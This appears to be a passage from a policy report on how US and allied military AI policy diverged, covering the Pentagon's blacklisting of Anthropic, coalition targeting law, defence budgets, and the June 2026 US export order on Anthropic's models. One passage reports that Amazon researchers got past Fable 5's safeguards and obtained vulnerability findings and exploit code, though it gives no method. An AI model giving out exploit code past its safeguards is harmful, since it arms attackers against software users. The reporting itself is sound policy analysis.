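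The Pentagon's working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that Air Force officials told the auditors they had trouble learning from other parts of the department while building their own oversight system. The Pentagon accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, to define how the council works and to deal with the staff shortage. The gap in meetings began before Trump took office and well before Pete Hegseth's memo of January 2026, so Hegseth's policy is not the only cause of the neglect of responsible AI.

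Contract terms are a third possible limit, because a supplier can forbid some legal uses of its product. Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" language in contracts to remove this limit. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's advice to contractors, predicted tension with AI companies' usage policies, and that tension was already serious at Anthropic.

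### What did Anthropic refuse?

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

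Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. Anthropic also believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address", so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Both sides could have been sincere and still disagreed, because the dispute was largely about who decides how the military may use AI. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank close to Trump, put the Pentagon's case well when he argued that a company can't expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private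 veto over lawful operations."

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

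In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove the company's products. The day after the designation, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said they were "very close here".

None of this did much to protect the allies. Anthropic's restriction covered surveillance of Americans but not of Belgians or Canadians, and its military terms allowed analysis of foreign intelligence. NATO's Ankara declaration set no terms for using AI models either.

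### Why did two courts disagree?

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She found that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had punished it for its public criticism, violating its constitutional right to free speech. She also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

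A month later a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic probably meant well, but the majority held that a company's motives don't matter under this definition.

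The majority also took seriously the fear that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. Lin had found that Anthropic could not see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon installed it. The appeals judges replied that the company trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones. This is a fair point, since the department wants new models within 30 days of release. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version before anyone uses it in operations, so they would have a chance to notice a harmful change.

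Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. A European supplier that restricted the Pentagon's use of its AI could presumably face this choice too.

The exclusion still stands, and the September decision did not change its scope. MeriTalk explained after rulings in April that contractors could not use Claude in Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and that other agencies could keep working with Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court's record of correcting panels that sided with the executive suggests it will probably agree, as Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's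 Case Next?*

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority as saying that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks. Judges in many allied countries also defer to ministers on defence, but a European minister may later have to defend the decision at the European Court of Human Rights.

European defence ministries might not have sided with Anthropic. They too dislike suppliers that can limit what they do with a weapon, as the rules for the EU's defence loans show. A Dutch minister could also accept Hegseth's wording, "any lawful use", and still have less freedom than Hegseth, because Dutch law includes the European Convention on Human Rights and so permits fewer uses.

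### Whose law applies in a shared headquarters?

Suppose a NATO headquarters is running an air campaign, and its American commander provides a model that the Pentagon bought under "any lawful use" terms. The model analyzes drone footage and intercepted messages and proposes 40 targets. The contract is between the Pentagon and an American company, so "lawful" almost certainly refers to the law that binds the United States. The contract doesn't authorize officers from other allied countries to do anything.

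The first target is an air-defence radar. An American colonel checks it under the law of war and American rules of engagement. Because people approve each target, the system is not an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09. It probably would not have broken Anthropic's restrictions either.

A German analyst then has to verify the target. German law and Additional Protocol I require the analyst to do what is feasible, which may mean getting new images if the supplier won't explain how the model produced its answer. A Canadian officer has the same treaty duty but is not subject to the European Court of Human Rights. All three would probably approve the radar as a target, but some might take longer than others, and the radar may have moved before the last approval.

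The second target is an oil terminal whose exports pay for the enemy's war. American lawyers generally accept "war-sustaining" targets such as this one. Most allied lawyers want a closer link to military action, such as proof that the terminal fuels tanks. If Dutch jets were due to attack it, the Dutch representative could refuse, since governments in a coalition normally keep a veto over what their own forces do.

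The commander could give the job to American jets, but a state that knowingly helps another break international law can share the responsibility. The Dutch might therefore also have to withhold their refuelling aircraft, and the Germans their intelligence. If the model had combined German intercepts with American images to find the terminal, the Germans would have helped before anyone asked them. The allies would need to agree on limits before connecting their data, and the model would need to record whose data it used for each target.

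The third case is an AI agent that sends targets of approved types straight to armed drones. American policy could allow this after a senior review. An ally that requires a person to confirm each target would have to keep its drones out of the system. Anthropic's terms would probably have forbidden this use, but a contract for "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the Pentagon. So an allied officer who wants a human check has to get it from commanders rather than the supplier.

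Even in these cases, the law often leaves the decision to politicians. British aircraft bombed oilfields in Syria in December 2015, and the government said this would reduce the money available to Islamic State. British lawyers could also point to the fighters' own use of the fuel, which suggests that allied governments can find a legal basis for a strike they want to make.

Germany's Constitutional Court has left its government similar discretion. In July 2025 it rejected a complaint from two Yemenis about American drone strikes that relied on the Ramstein air base in Germany. The court held that Germany could have a duty to act if there were a serious danger of systematic violations of international law, but that the conditions were not met. A German government can cite this ruling to justify either continuing or ending its support for American operations.

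### How much of the gap is law?

Legal differences can't explain why the two sides moved apart after January 2025. The European Convention dates from 1950, Additional Protocol I from 1977, and the AI Act from 2024. None of them bound the United States when it promoted responsible military AI in 2023 or when it voted against the UN resolutions in 2025, and no new statute required it to change its vote.

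The allies' positions also do not follow their legal obligations. The Baltic states and the Netherlands have nearly the same obligations, yet they voted differently on autonomous weapons in 2024. The Baltic states changed their votes a year later with no change in their obligations on AI. Canada, which is outside both the European Convention and the AI Act, writes about military AI much as continental governments do. Britain has been in the Convention since the 1950s but writes more like the United States.

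Governments also change the law when it prevents something they badly want. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines so that they could use mines against a Russian invasion. If they came to think that human control of AI would make them lose a war, they would probably try to avoid it too.

Legal differences better explain why the allies moved less than the United States did. Much of what limits American military AI is policy, so Hegseth could change a good deal of it in a six-page memo. Allied ministers who wanted to do the same would face treaty duties and a court they don't control. These constraints make sudden changes harder and give officials a reason to ask for documents and tests even when ministers are in a hurry.

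Legal differences also explain some of the vocabulary. A government that may have to account for a strike in court will naturally write about traceability and responsibility. But the Pentagon also wrote about them in 2020, under nearly the same laws as today. Its retreat from that language and the allies' decision to keep it were both political choices.

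## Do smaller budgets and the war in Ukraine explain the allied view?

Smaller budgets explain less of the allied view than they seem to, because access to frontier models is one of the cheaper parts of military AI. Most military AI spending goes on drones and data centres. Still, allied defence ministries have far less money than the Pentagon and may need it soon for a war with Russia, and either fact could make frontier AI look like a luxury.

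### What has the Pentagon asked for?

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). The request included $53.6 billion for drones and related work, $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure (much of it government-owned), $2.4 billion for secret AI projects, and $500 million for Pete Hegseth's Pace-Setting Projects.

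This was far more than the $13.4 billion the Pentagon had requested for AI and autonomy a year earlier, of which $9.4 billion was for aerial drones (CDO Magazine, *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request*, 2025).

Congress may never provide most of the new money, which is in a $350 billion package that Republicans would have to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Mesa (2026) reports in *Trump pushes $350B military bill* that House Republicans' own plan in July had only $60 billion for defence. The Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee has said that the full package is "not going to happen".

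Senators have proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the package into the regular budget. They put missile defence, drones and munitions first, according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Europe's priorities are much the same. Funding for the AI infrastructure looks less secure, since its procurement line has no money in the regular budget request and had none in the two previous years, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request*.

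The Pentagon's deals with frontier labs are much smaller. It committed roughly $800 million through contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and in 2026 it signed agreements with seven AI companies for classified systems, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* (2026). It has since excluded Anthropic.

### How do allied budgets compare?

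Britain gives the most detailed figures. *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) sets out £298 billion of UK defence spending over four years, with over £5 billion for uncrewed and autonomous systems and £300 million for four named AI programmes.

| Buyer | What the money is for | Amount | Why it is hard to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | AI computing infrastructure | $46 billion | A request, covering several years |
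| United States | Drones and related work | $53.6 billion | A request, and over half is for logistics and defence against drones |
| United States | Contracts with four frontier labs | About $800 million | Leaves out the chips and software around the models |
| Britain | Uncrewed and autonomous systems | Over £5 billion in four years | Includes naval mine-hunting |
| Britain | Four named AI programmes | £300 million in four years | Leaves out AI inside other programmes |
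| France | Defence AI agency, AMIAD | About €300 million a year | Leaves out most AI inside weapons |
| EU | European Defence Fund | About €1 billion a year | Covers all defence research |
| EU | AI gigafactories | €10 billion of public money | Civilian |

Germany's military AI money is mostly inside larger weapons and software programmes, which makes it difficult to separate out.

The $46 billion American request is over 100 times Britain's £300 million, but the comparison is misleading because the American money is for data centres and the British money is mostly for software and small teams. The closest European equivalent to the Pentagon's data centres is the EU's gigafactory plan, which the Commission designed for companies and researchers.

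Shares of the defence budget are a fairer measure. The American drone request, excluding logistics and defence against drones, is about $26 billion, or 1.8% of the $1.45 trillion the Pentagon requested for the year. Britain's £5 billion is 1.7% of its four-year defence budget. The Pentagon probably buys additional drones through its regular budget, but on these figures Britain gives drones about as much priority as the United States does.

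AI's share of each budget depends heavily on what counts as AI. The Pentagon's AI items add up to 3.4% of its requested budget, and Britain's four programmes to 0.1%. But British ministers also plan to spend £7.5 billion on military networks, cloud computing and a "Digital Targeting Web" that uses AI to connect sensors with weapons. Counting all of that as AI would raise the British share to 2.6%. The American share is therefore between 1.3 and 34 times the British share, a range too wide to support a strong argument.

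The American totals vary too. MeriTalk reports $58.5 billion for "AI and joint command and control", which includes the $46 billion for infrastructure. Defence Blog puts the same infrastructure at $4.2 billion because it counts only the procurement account.

### Are the allies too poor for frontier AI?

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, thinks money is a large part of the allies' problem. "They don't have the resources that we do," he told a conference in Washington in September 2026, referring to NATO members and the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. He said the allies also lacked America's experience and scale, and that his office was helping them avoid the Pentagon's mistakes.

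He is clearly right about computing power, since no ally could match a $46 billion programme of military data centres. But an ally doesn't need its own data centres to use a frontier model, because it can buy access to one. The Pentagon's four contracts average about $200 million (£150 million). A contract of that size would equal half of what Britain has set aside for its named AI programmes, but only 0.05% of its four-year defence budget. A British government that thought frontier models were decisive could easily afford one.

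A small ministry could also use AI for many everyday tasks. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that American staff can use their new military version of ChatGPT for planning, logistics and administration, including filling out travel forms.

Money may not be the main obstacle to allies using AI when they fight together. *Coalition Operations*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, looked at AI systems that help commanders make decisions. It found that the primary obstacles to coalitions using them were "political or bureaucratic in nature." Larger budgets would not settle, for example, which allies may see each other's intelligence.

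Small budgets do help explain why allies seldom talk of building AGI themselves. They don't explain why an ally would doubt that AGI matters.

### What does Ukraine show?

The Next Web replied to Stanley that Ukraine has far fewer resources than the Five Eyes countries but has fought effectively with cheap autonomous systems that its engineers improve every few weeks. A poorer buyer may also find it easier to drop a bad supplier, because it isn't tied to a programme that lasts for years. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) likewise argue that much smaller armed forces can hold their own with cheap, precise systems that use AI.

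Richer countries want to learn from Ukraine's experience. In August 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an agreement that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. This weakens Stanley's point about experience, since an ally may learn more about drones from Ukraine than from the United States.

But the war in Ukraine is a poor test of whether frontier AI matters. Russia has no frontier lab, so the war can't show how cheap drones would fare against an enemy with much better models. Ukraine has also relied on foreign money, satellites and intelligence. Frontier models could also speed up adaptation, because they are good at writing software. A country that updates its drones every three weeks with human programmers might do it in days with better AI.

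The United States can also learn from a more recent war of its own, the 2026 campaign against Iran known as Operation Epic Fury. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the US military's Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude in the campaign through the Maven Smart System, and they conclude that AI is now central to American warfighting. In the same campaign, according to Cole and Wilkinson, an American strike on a school allegedly relied on out-of-date data. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, and the people checking it missed the error. An American planner can conclude from this war that frontier models are already useful in battle, but it also gives an allied lawyer reason to argue that commanders need to check the models' output more carefully.

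The United States has also learned from the war in Ukraine. The Pentagon's drone request cites "lessons learned from recent conflicts". *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, said in June that the department might give up some "exquisite" weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones if the reconciliation package failed. Enthusiasm for cheap drones therefore does not explain how the allies differ from the United States.

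### Does a nearer enemy make AI seem less urgent?

British ministers cite a NATO warning that Russia could be ready to attack the alliance by the end of this decade. French officials have given a similar date for a possible major war. An army with three or four years to prepare will naturally give shells and air defence priority over concerns about superintelligence.

American policy on frontier AI is directed at China rather than Russia. ICDS describes a presidential memorandum that calls for faster military use of frontier AI and for protecting the models from Chinese influence. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that Stanley rejected calls to slow AI development, saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". That argument makes sense against China but would make little sense against Russia.

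The spending plans fit this difference. Britain will spend £11.1 billion on weapons and munitions over four years, 37 times as much as on its named AI programmes. It has also set aside £790 million to protect its territory and overseas bases from aircraft, drones and missiles. In its $350 billion package, the Pentagon asked for almost equal amounts for munitions ($47 billion) and AI infrastructure ($46 billion). It also buys munitions through its regular budget, so the full contrast with Britain is smaller, but still large.

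The allied view partly reflects a division of labour that Washington wants. The Trump administration has pressed Europeans to take more responsibility for defending Europe. At the Ankara summit, European allies and Canada agreed to do so, and member states announced more than $50 billion of new procurement, according to Clifford Chance's *The NATO Summit in Ankara* (2026). An ally that concentrates on Russia is doing what the Americans asked, and it would be unfair to treat its purchases as proof that it doesn't understand AI.

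The deadline set by the Russian threat explains the allied view less well than the identity of the adversary does. Defence ministries often pay for equipment years before they receive it. The largest item in Britain's plan is £63.6 billion for nuclear weapons and submarines, and the first of the new missile submarines will not enter service until the early 2030s. If ministers believed that AGI would arrive at about the same time and transform war, a looming Russian threat would not stop them from preparing for it.

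Frontier AI is also not necessarily further away than the Russian threat. If the length of task that AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, it would grow about a thousandfold by the end of 2029. That pace may well not hold, but a ministry planning for 2030 should at least consider the possibility. Cybersecurity officials already do. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies, which include Britain's and Canada's, warned in June 2026 that frontier models would transform both attack and defence, and that the timeline was "not years, it is months."

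Britain's plan makes some allowance for this by leaving part of the money for 2030 to 2035 unallocated, because ministers expect to buy technology that does not exist yet. It also gives £100 million to Project FRONTIER and related work, partly to prepare for what it calls "Transformational AI". The sum is small, but it shows that a government can worry about Russia and advanced AI at the same time.

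### Do Poland and Estonia see AI differently?

If being close to Russia made governments care less about frontier AI, the effect should be most visible in Poland and Estonia. The evidence is thin, and the clearest statements come from research institutes rather than ministries.

ICDS, in Tallinn, about 200 kilometres from the Russian border, wants European allies to be able to use military AI, "especially in the form of advanced models", without the United States. It wants those models to coordinate attacks across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, and it wants Europe to build a complete AI industry of its own. This is more ambitious than what most western European defence ministries have published. PISM, in Warsaw, by contrast, advises giving up on AGI, so two institutes in countries that border Russia disagree about how much frontier AI matters.

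Fear of Russia seems to affect attitudes to weapons restrictions more consistently. Poland and Estonia, unlike Britain and France, abstained on the UN's autonomous weapons resolution in 2024 and have since left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

Britain is much further from Russia but talks about frontier AI more than most allies do. It has also used race language about Russia. The Watch's *U.K. Minister* reported that in 2024 Pat McFadden, then a British minister responsible for national security, spoke of a "new AI arms race". He wanted NATO to better understand Russia's use of AI and warned of cyberattacks on countries that support Ukraine. A government can therefore adopt race framing without treating China as the main rival, though McFadden was talking about using AI, not about reaching AGI first.

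### Have bigger budgets changed the language?

In 2025 NATO members agreed to raise core defence spending to 3.5% of GDP by 2035. British ministers promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems in the UK government's 2025 announcement *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*. A year later the figure had risen to over £5 billion for roughly the same period.

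The language also became more urgent. Britain's 2026 plan calls investment in AI "a strategic necessity to outpace adversaries" and says of modern war that "Speed is decisive". Both phrases resemble Hegseth's language, but the plan also promises clear policies on responsible use, which it calls critical to keeping the trust of the armed forces and the public.

The new money probably did not cause the change, because McFadden spoke of an arms race, and NATO wanted generative AI "as soon as possible", before most of that money existed. British ministers have also increased their rhetoric on AI much more than their spending, since £300 million over four years is a modest sum for a strategic necessity. The war in Ukraine and rapid progress in AI are better explanations, and both would have made ministers more impatient even if their budgets had stayed the same.

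## How does dependence on the United States shape what allies say?

Allied governments get the best AI models from the United States, and most also rely on it for defence. A minister in London or Warsaw who criticises American AI policy is therefore criticising both a supplier and a protector. Two well-known theories of international politics lead to opposite predictions about what that minister will do.

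The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the alliance dilemma in 1984. A weaker ally fears both abandonment, in which its patron fails to help it in a crisis, and entrapment, in which it is drawn into the patron's quarrels. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other. If the Dutch government backs Washington against China, Washington has more reason to defend the Netherlands, but Dutch companies may lose Chinese customers. Snyder expected the most dependent allies to worry mainly about abandonment and so to stay close to their patron.

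Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described weaponized interdependence in 2019. Networks such as international bank payments run through a few hubs, and a state with legal power over a hub can spy on other countries' traffic or cut them off. In 2012, for example, most Iranian banks lost access to SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for cross-border payments. A frontier lab's servers are also a hub. The US government can use the Cloud Act to get data from American companies and export controls to cut off their customers. Countries that see a government use such power have good reason to look for ways to avoid the hub.

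Dependence should make allies echo Washington, or at least avoid criticising it, according to Snyder's theory, but seek alternatives according to Farrell and Newman's. The United States cut off all the allies from two frontier models on the same day in June 2026, which makes their reactions a useful test of the two theories.

### What do the allies depend on?

European armed forces rely on the United States for nuclear deterrence, satellite intelligence and much of their air refuelling. In March 2025 the Trump administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, so allied officials had recently seen the United States cut off support during a war.

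Two weeks after the sharing resumed, NATO's Communications and Information Agency completed its purchase of a version of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations. Maven gathers satellite images, drone footage and reports in one place and helps officers find targets and plan. NATO took six months from stating what it needed to signing the contract, so work on the purchase had started well before the pause, but the pause did not stop it.

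The same agency signed a cloud contract with Google in November 2025 for a NATO training and analysis centre in Poland. The system is air-gapped (not connected to the public internet), so Google can't switch it off remotely, but NATO would still need Google for updates and repairs. Losing that support would affect NATO more slowly than losing a subscription to a model on an American company's servers, which can end within hours.

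Civilian dependence is broad, but it is still fairly shallow for frontier models. Nolan reports that the EU relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology. In *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, Shamir (2026) points out that European public bodies have built American cloud services deeply into their work but haven't yet done the same with leading American models. Losing access to those models in 2026 was therefore likely to do much less damage than losing it a few years later.

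### What happened in June 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model could beat human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems. European governments wanted access for the same purpose. Quartz (2026) reports that European Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask for it. It also reports that Anthropic wanted clearance from Washington before admitting foreign governments, and that Washington had blocked some earlier attempts to widen the programme. The American government therefore had an informal veto before it issued any order.

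By early June Anthropic had offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, although an ENISA source told Agence Europe that this had "not yet been confirmed".

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5 to the public. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against use in hacking. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to stop any foreign national from using either model, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

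The government acted because Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and every model tested, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, could write the same code. If these results are right, allied users could still get the capabilities described in the Amazon report from a Chinese company, despite the order.

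Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but the officials who raised the alarm may have overreacted. *The Anthropic episode* (Christakis, 2026) cites a New York Times report that some of them later considered the document behind the order misleading. Their underlying worry was still reasonable, because a broader way around the safeguards could have given any Fable user the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for its partners.

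The administration seems to have wanted a short suspension. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and get the model back into general release "as soon as possible" (InfoQ, 2026). On 26 June Commerce let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. There were more than 100 of them, all American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases.

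In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises. The allies therefore had no guarantee that they would keep their restored access to Fable.

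### Why did lawyers call the order novel?

Lutnick used an "is-informed letter", a notice to a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. He cited a 2018 law on emerging technologies essential to national security and a rule meant to keep American goods from foreign military intelligence services. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies several ways he went beyond earlier practice.

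He appeared to treat the model itself as a controlled technology. A Biden-era rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only a model's weights. A French engineer who uses Fable through a website never receives those weights.

He also treated remote access as an export. The department had said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on someone else's servers is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors doubted the department already had it.

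The rule on military intelligence applies to specific countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreigner. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. He lifted the controls before a court ruled on that claim, so allied governments can't safely assume that a similar order would be illegal.

### Was the order aimed at allies?

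Christakis, a French law professor, argues that the administration did not set out to target foreigners. It reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, including Americans. The company refused, and officials had no clear legal power to recall an AI model inside the United States. Export controls were the strongest tool available, and they work by distinguishing Americans from foreigners. The United States drew a similar line in the 1990s, when it restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely.

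The argument that the order was not directed at the allies is persuasive for 12 June, since a government that wanted to keep Fable for Americans would not have accepted their losing it too. The argument is weaker for the two weeks that followed. When Commerce began restoring access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, it put American organisations first, and British and European defenders had to wait.

Whether a cut-off is deliberate or accidental probably matters less to an allied defence ministry than to a lawyer. A hospital in Lyon would lose its software whether Washington was worried about France, China or Anthropic. An accidental cut-off may even be harder to prepare for, because good relations with Washington would do little to prevent it.

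### What did allied leaders say?

Two days after the order, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier acknowledged that powerful models raised "serious cybersecurity concerns", but said that measures in response "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to Reuters' *EU Commission looking at practical consequences of Anthropic decision, spokesperson says*. He called the episode "a further illustration" of Europe's need for technological sovereignty. Three days later, at the G7 summit in Évian, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. "We use each other's trusted technology," she said, arguing that both sides would gain if Europe used the best models. The Commission's statements within that week thus supported both predictions.

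Emmanuel Macron was harsher in public. He called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier AI, but described their response as "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). This argument was shrewd because the administration wants the world to adopt American technology.

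Macron also used part of the American framing. He told the G7 that democracies wanted to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian governments and should therefore work together. An ally can cite the contest with China as a reason for Washington to share its models, whether or not it cares much about winning.

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", but that Canada would be doing something wrong if it failed to "build out and diversify". Gillies and Ma (2026), in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, report that he linked the order to Canada's dependence on the American market for over 70% of its exports. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he added, making much the same argument about trade as about AI.

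Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied the White House to exempt Britain from the Anthropic AI ban, but a source close to Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. In public, AI minister Kanishka Narayan drew a lesson about British weakness, saying that the most capable models were now "the fundamental fault line for who wins and who loses in warfare", according to Nolan.

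In the House of Lords on 16 June, a minister stressed that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested both models before their release. When asked about the conditions for lifting the ban, she said "it is not for me" to discuss American export decisions (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, 2026).

Politicians outside government were much less restrained. Christakis quotes the French left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon calling France "a digital colony of the U.S." According to Shamir, Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The contrast with Macron, who still needed something from Trump, fits Snyder's theory quite well, but it is only modest evidence because candidates usually speak more freely than presidents on any subject.

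### Did talks with Washington restore access?

The G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. The partners could be countries or companies, and they would use the models to strengthen their defences against rivals such as China. Macron expected progress within weeks. The scheme would have made the allies' access more secure, though the United States would still have chosen the partners.

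EU officials also raised the ban in Washington in late June. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said she had "addressed that myself with the Trump administration" and had spoken to Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *EU and White House Met on Anthropic Access Following Ban*. She wanted both access to the American models and more European models, a sensible position but a difficult one to negotiate from.

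There is little sign that these talks ended the ban. Lutnick lifted it after Anthropic made commitments to the American government, not in exchange for anything from Europe. Officials had already indicated that they would rather lift the ban worldwide than exempt particular countries (City AM, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). Amodei's meeting with Trump at the G7 may have helped more, since Trump later said he no longer saw Anthropic as a national security threat (The Next Web, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*, 2026).

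Europeans also had less access than Americans after the ban was lifted. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use. The agency had waited about three months for Mythos 5, roughly as long as China's lag on Raschka's index.

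### Did policy change, or only language?

Before the ban, governments had already announced many of the measures they later presented as answers to it. The Commission published its sovereignty package on 3 June. On 4 June, Carney launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy that already treated reliance on foreign cloud companies as a weakness, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Fund also predated the ban.

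The order made AI sovereignty a more urgent subject in Britain but barely changed government policy, as House of Lords debates on 1 and 16 June show. In the first, held before the order, the government said the fund would reduce strategic dependence but was not meant to "achieve total UK self-sufficiency", according to Hansard's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026). In the second, held after it, the minister defined sovereignty as "building leverage over key parts of the value chain", by which she meant making technology that others need. She pointed to existing plans worth £1.6 billion, including £1.1 billion for AI hardware. When Lord Tarassenko proposed a British sovereign model, which he thought would cost millions of pounds rather than billions, she promised only to ask her department.

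The Commission's plan on cybersecurity and AI came in July, after the ban, but officials were already working on it in June. According to Techzine, the plan led to work with ENISA on a blueprint for access to advanced models and a secure platform for testing them, due by the end of 2026. The plan is a useful response to the problem Europeans faced in June, but it is meant to manage dependence on foreign models rather than end it.

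The EU also gained some legal leverage on 2 August, when the Commission became able to demand access to models under the AI Act and require developers to reduce the models' risks. But if Washington prohibited a lab from giving that access, the lab would have to break US or EU rules or leave the European market. The Commission could punish the lab but could not make Washington issue a licence.

Canada turned more visibly towards Europe. Carney addressed the European Parliament in September, and Canada has sought closer digital ties with the EU. Europe may be a more reliable partner than the United States, but it also wants concessions in return, and the Canadian law professor Michael Geist objects to the terms. His *What If the U.S. Demanded This* suggests that Canadians would be alarmed if Washington asked for similar conditions, such as an open cloud market and limits on a "Buy Canadian"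 policy.

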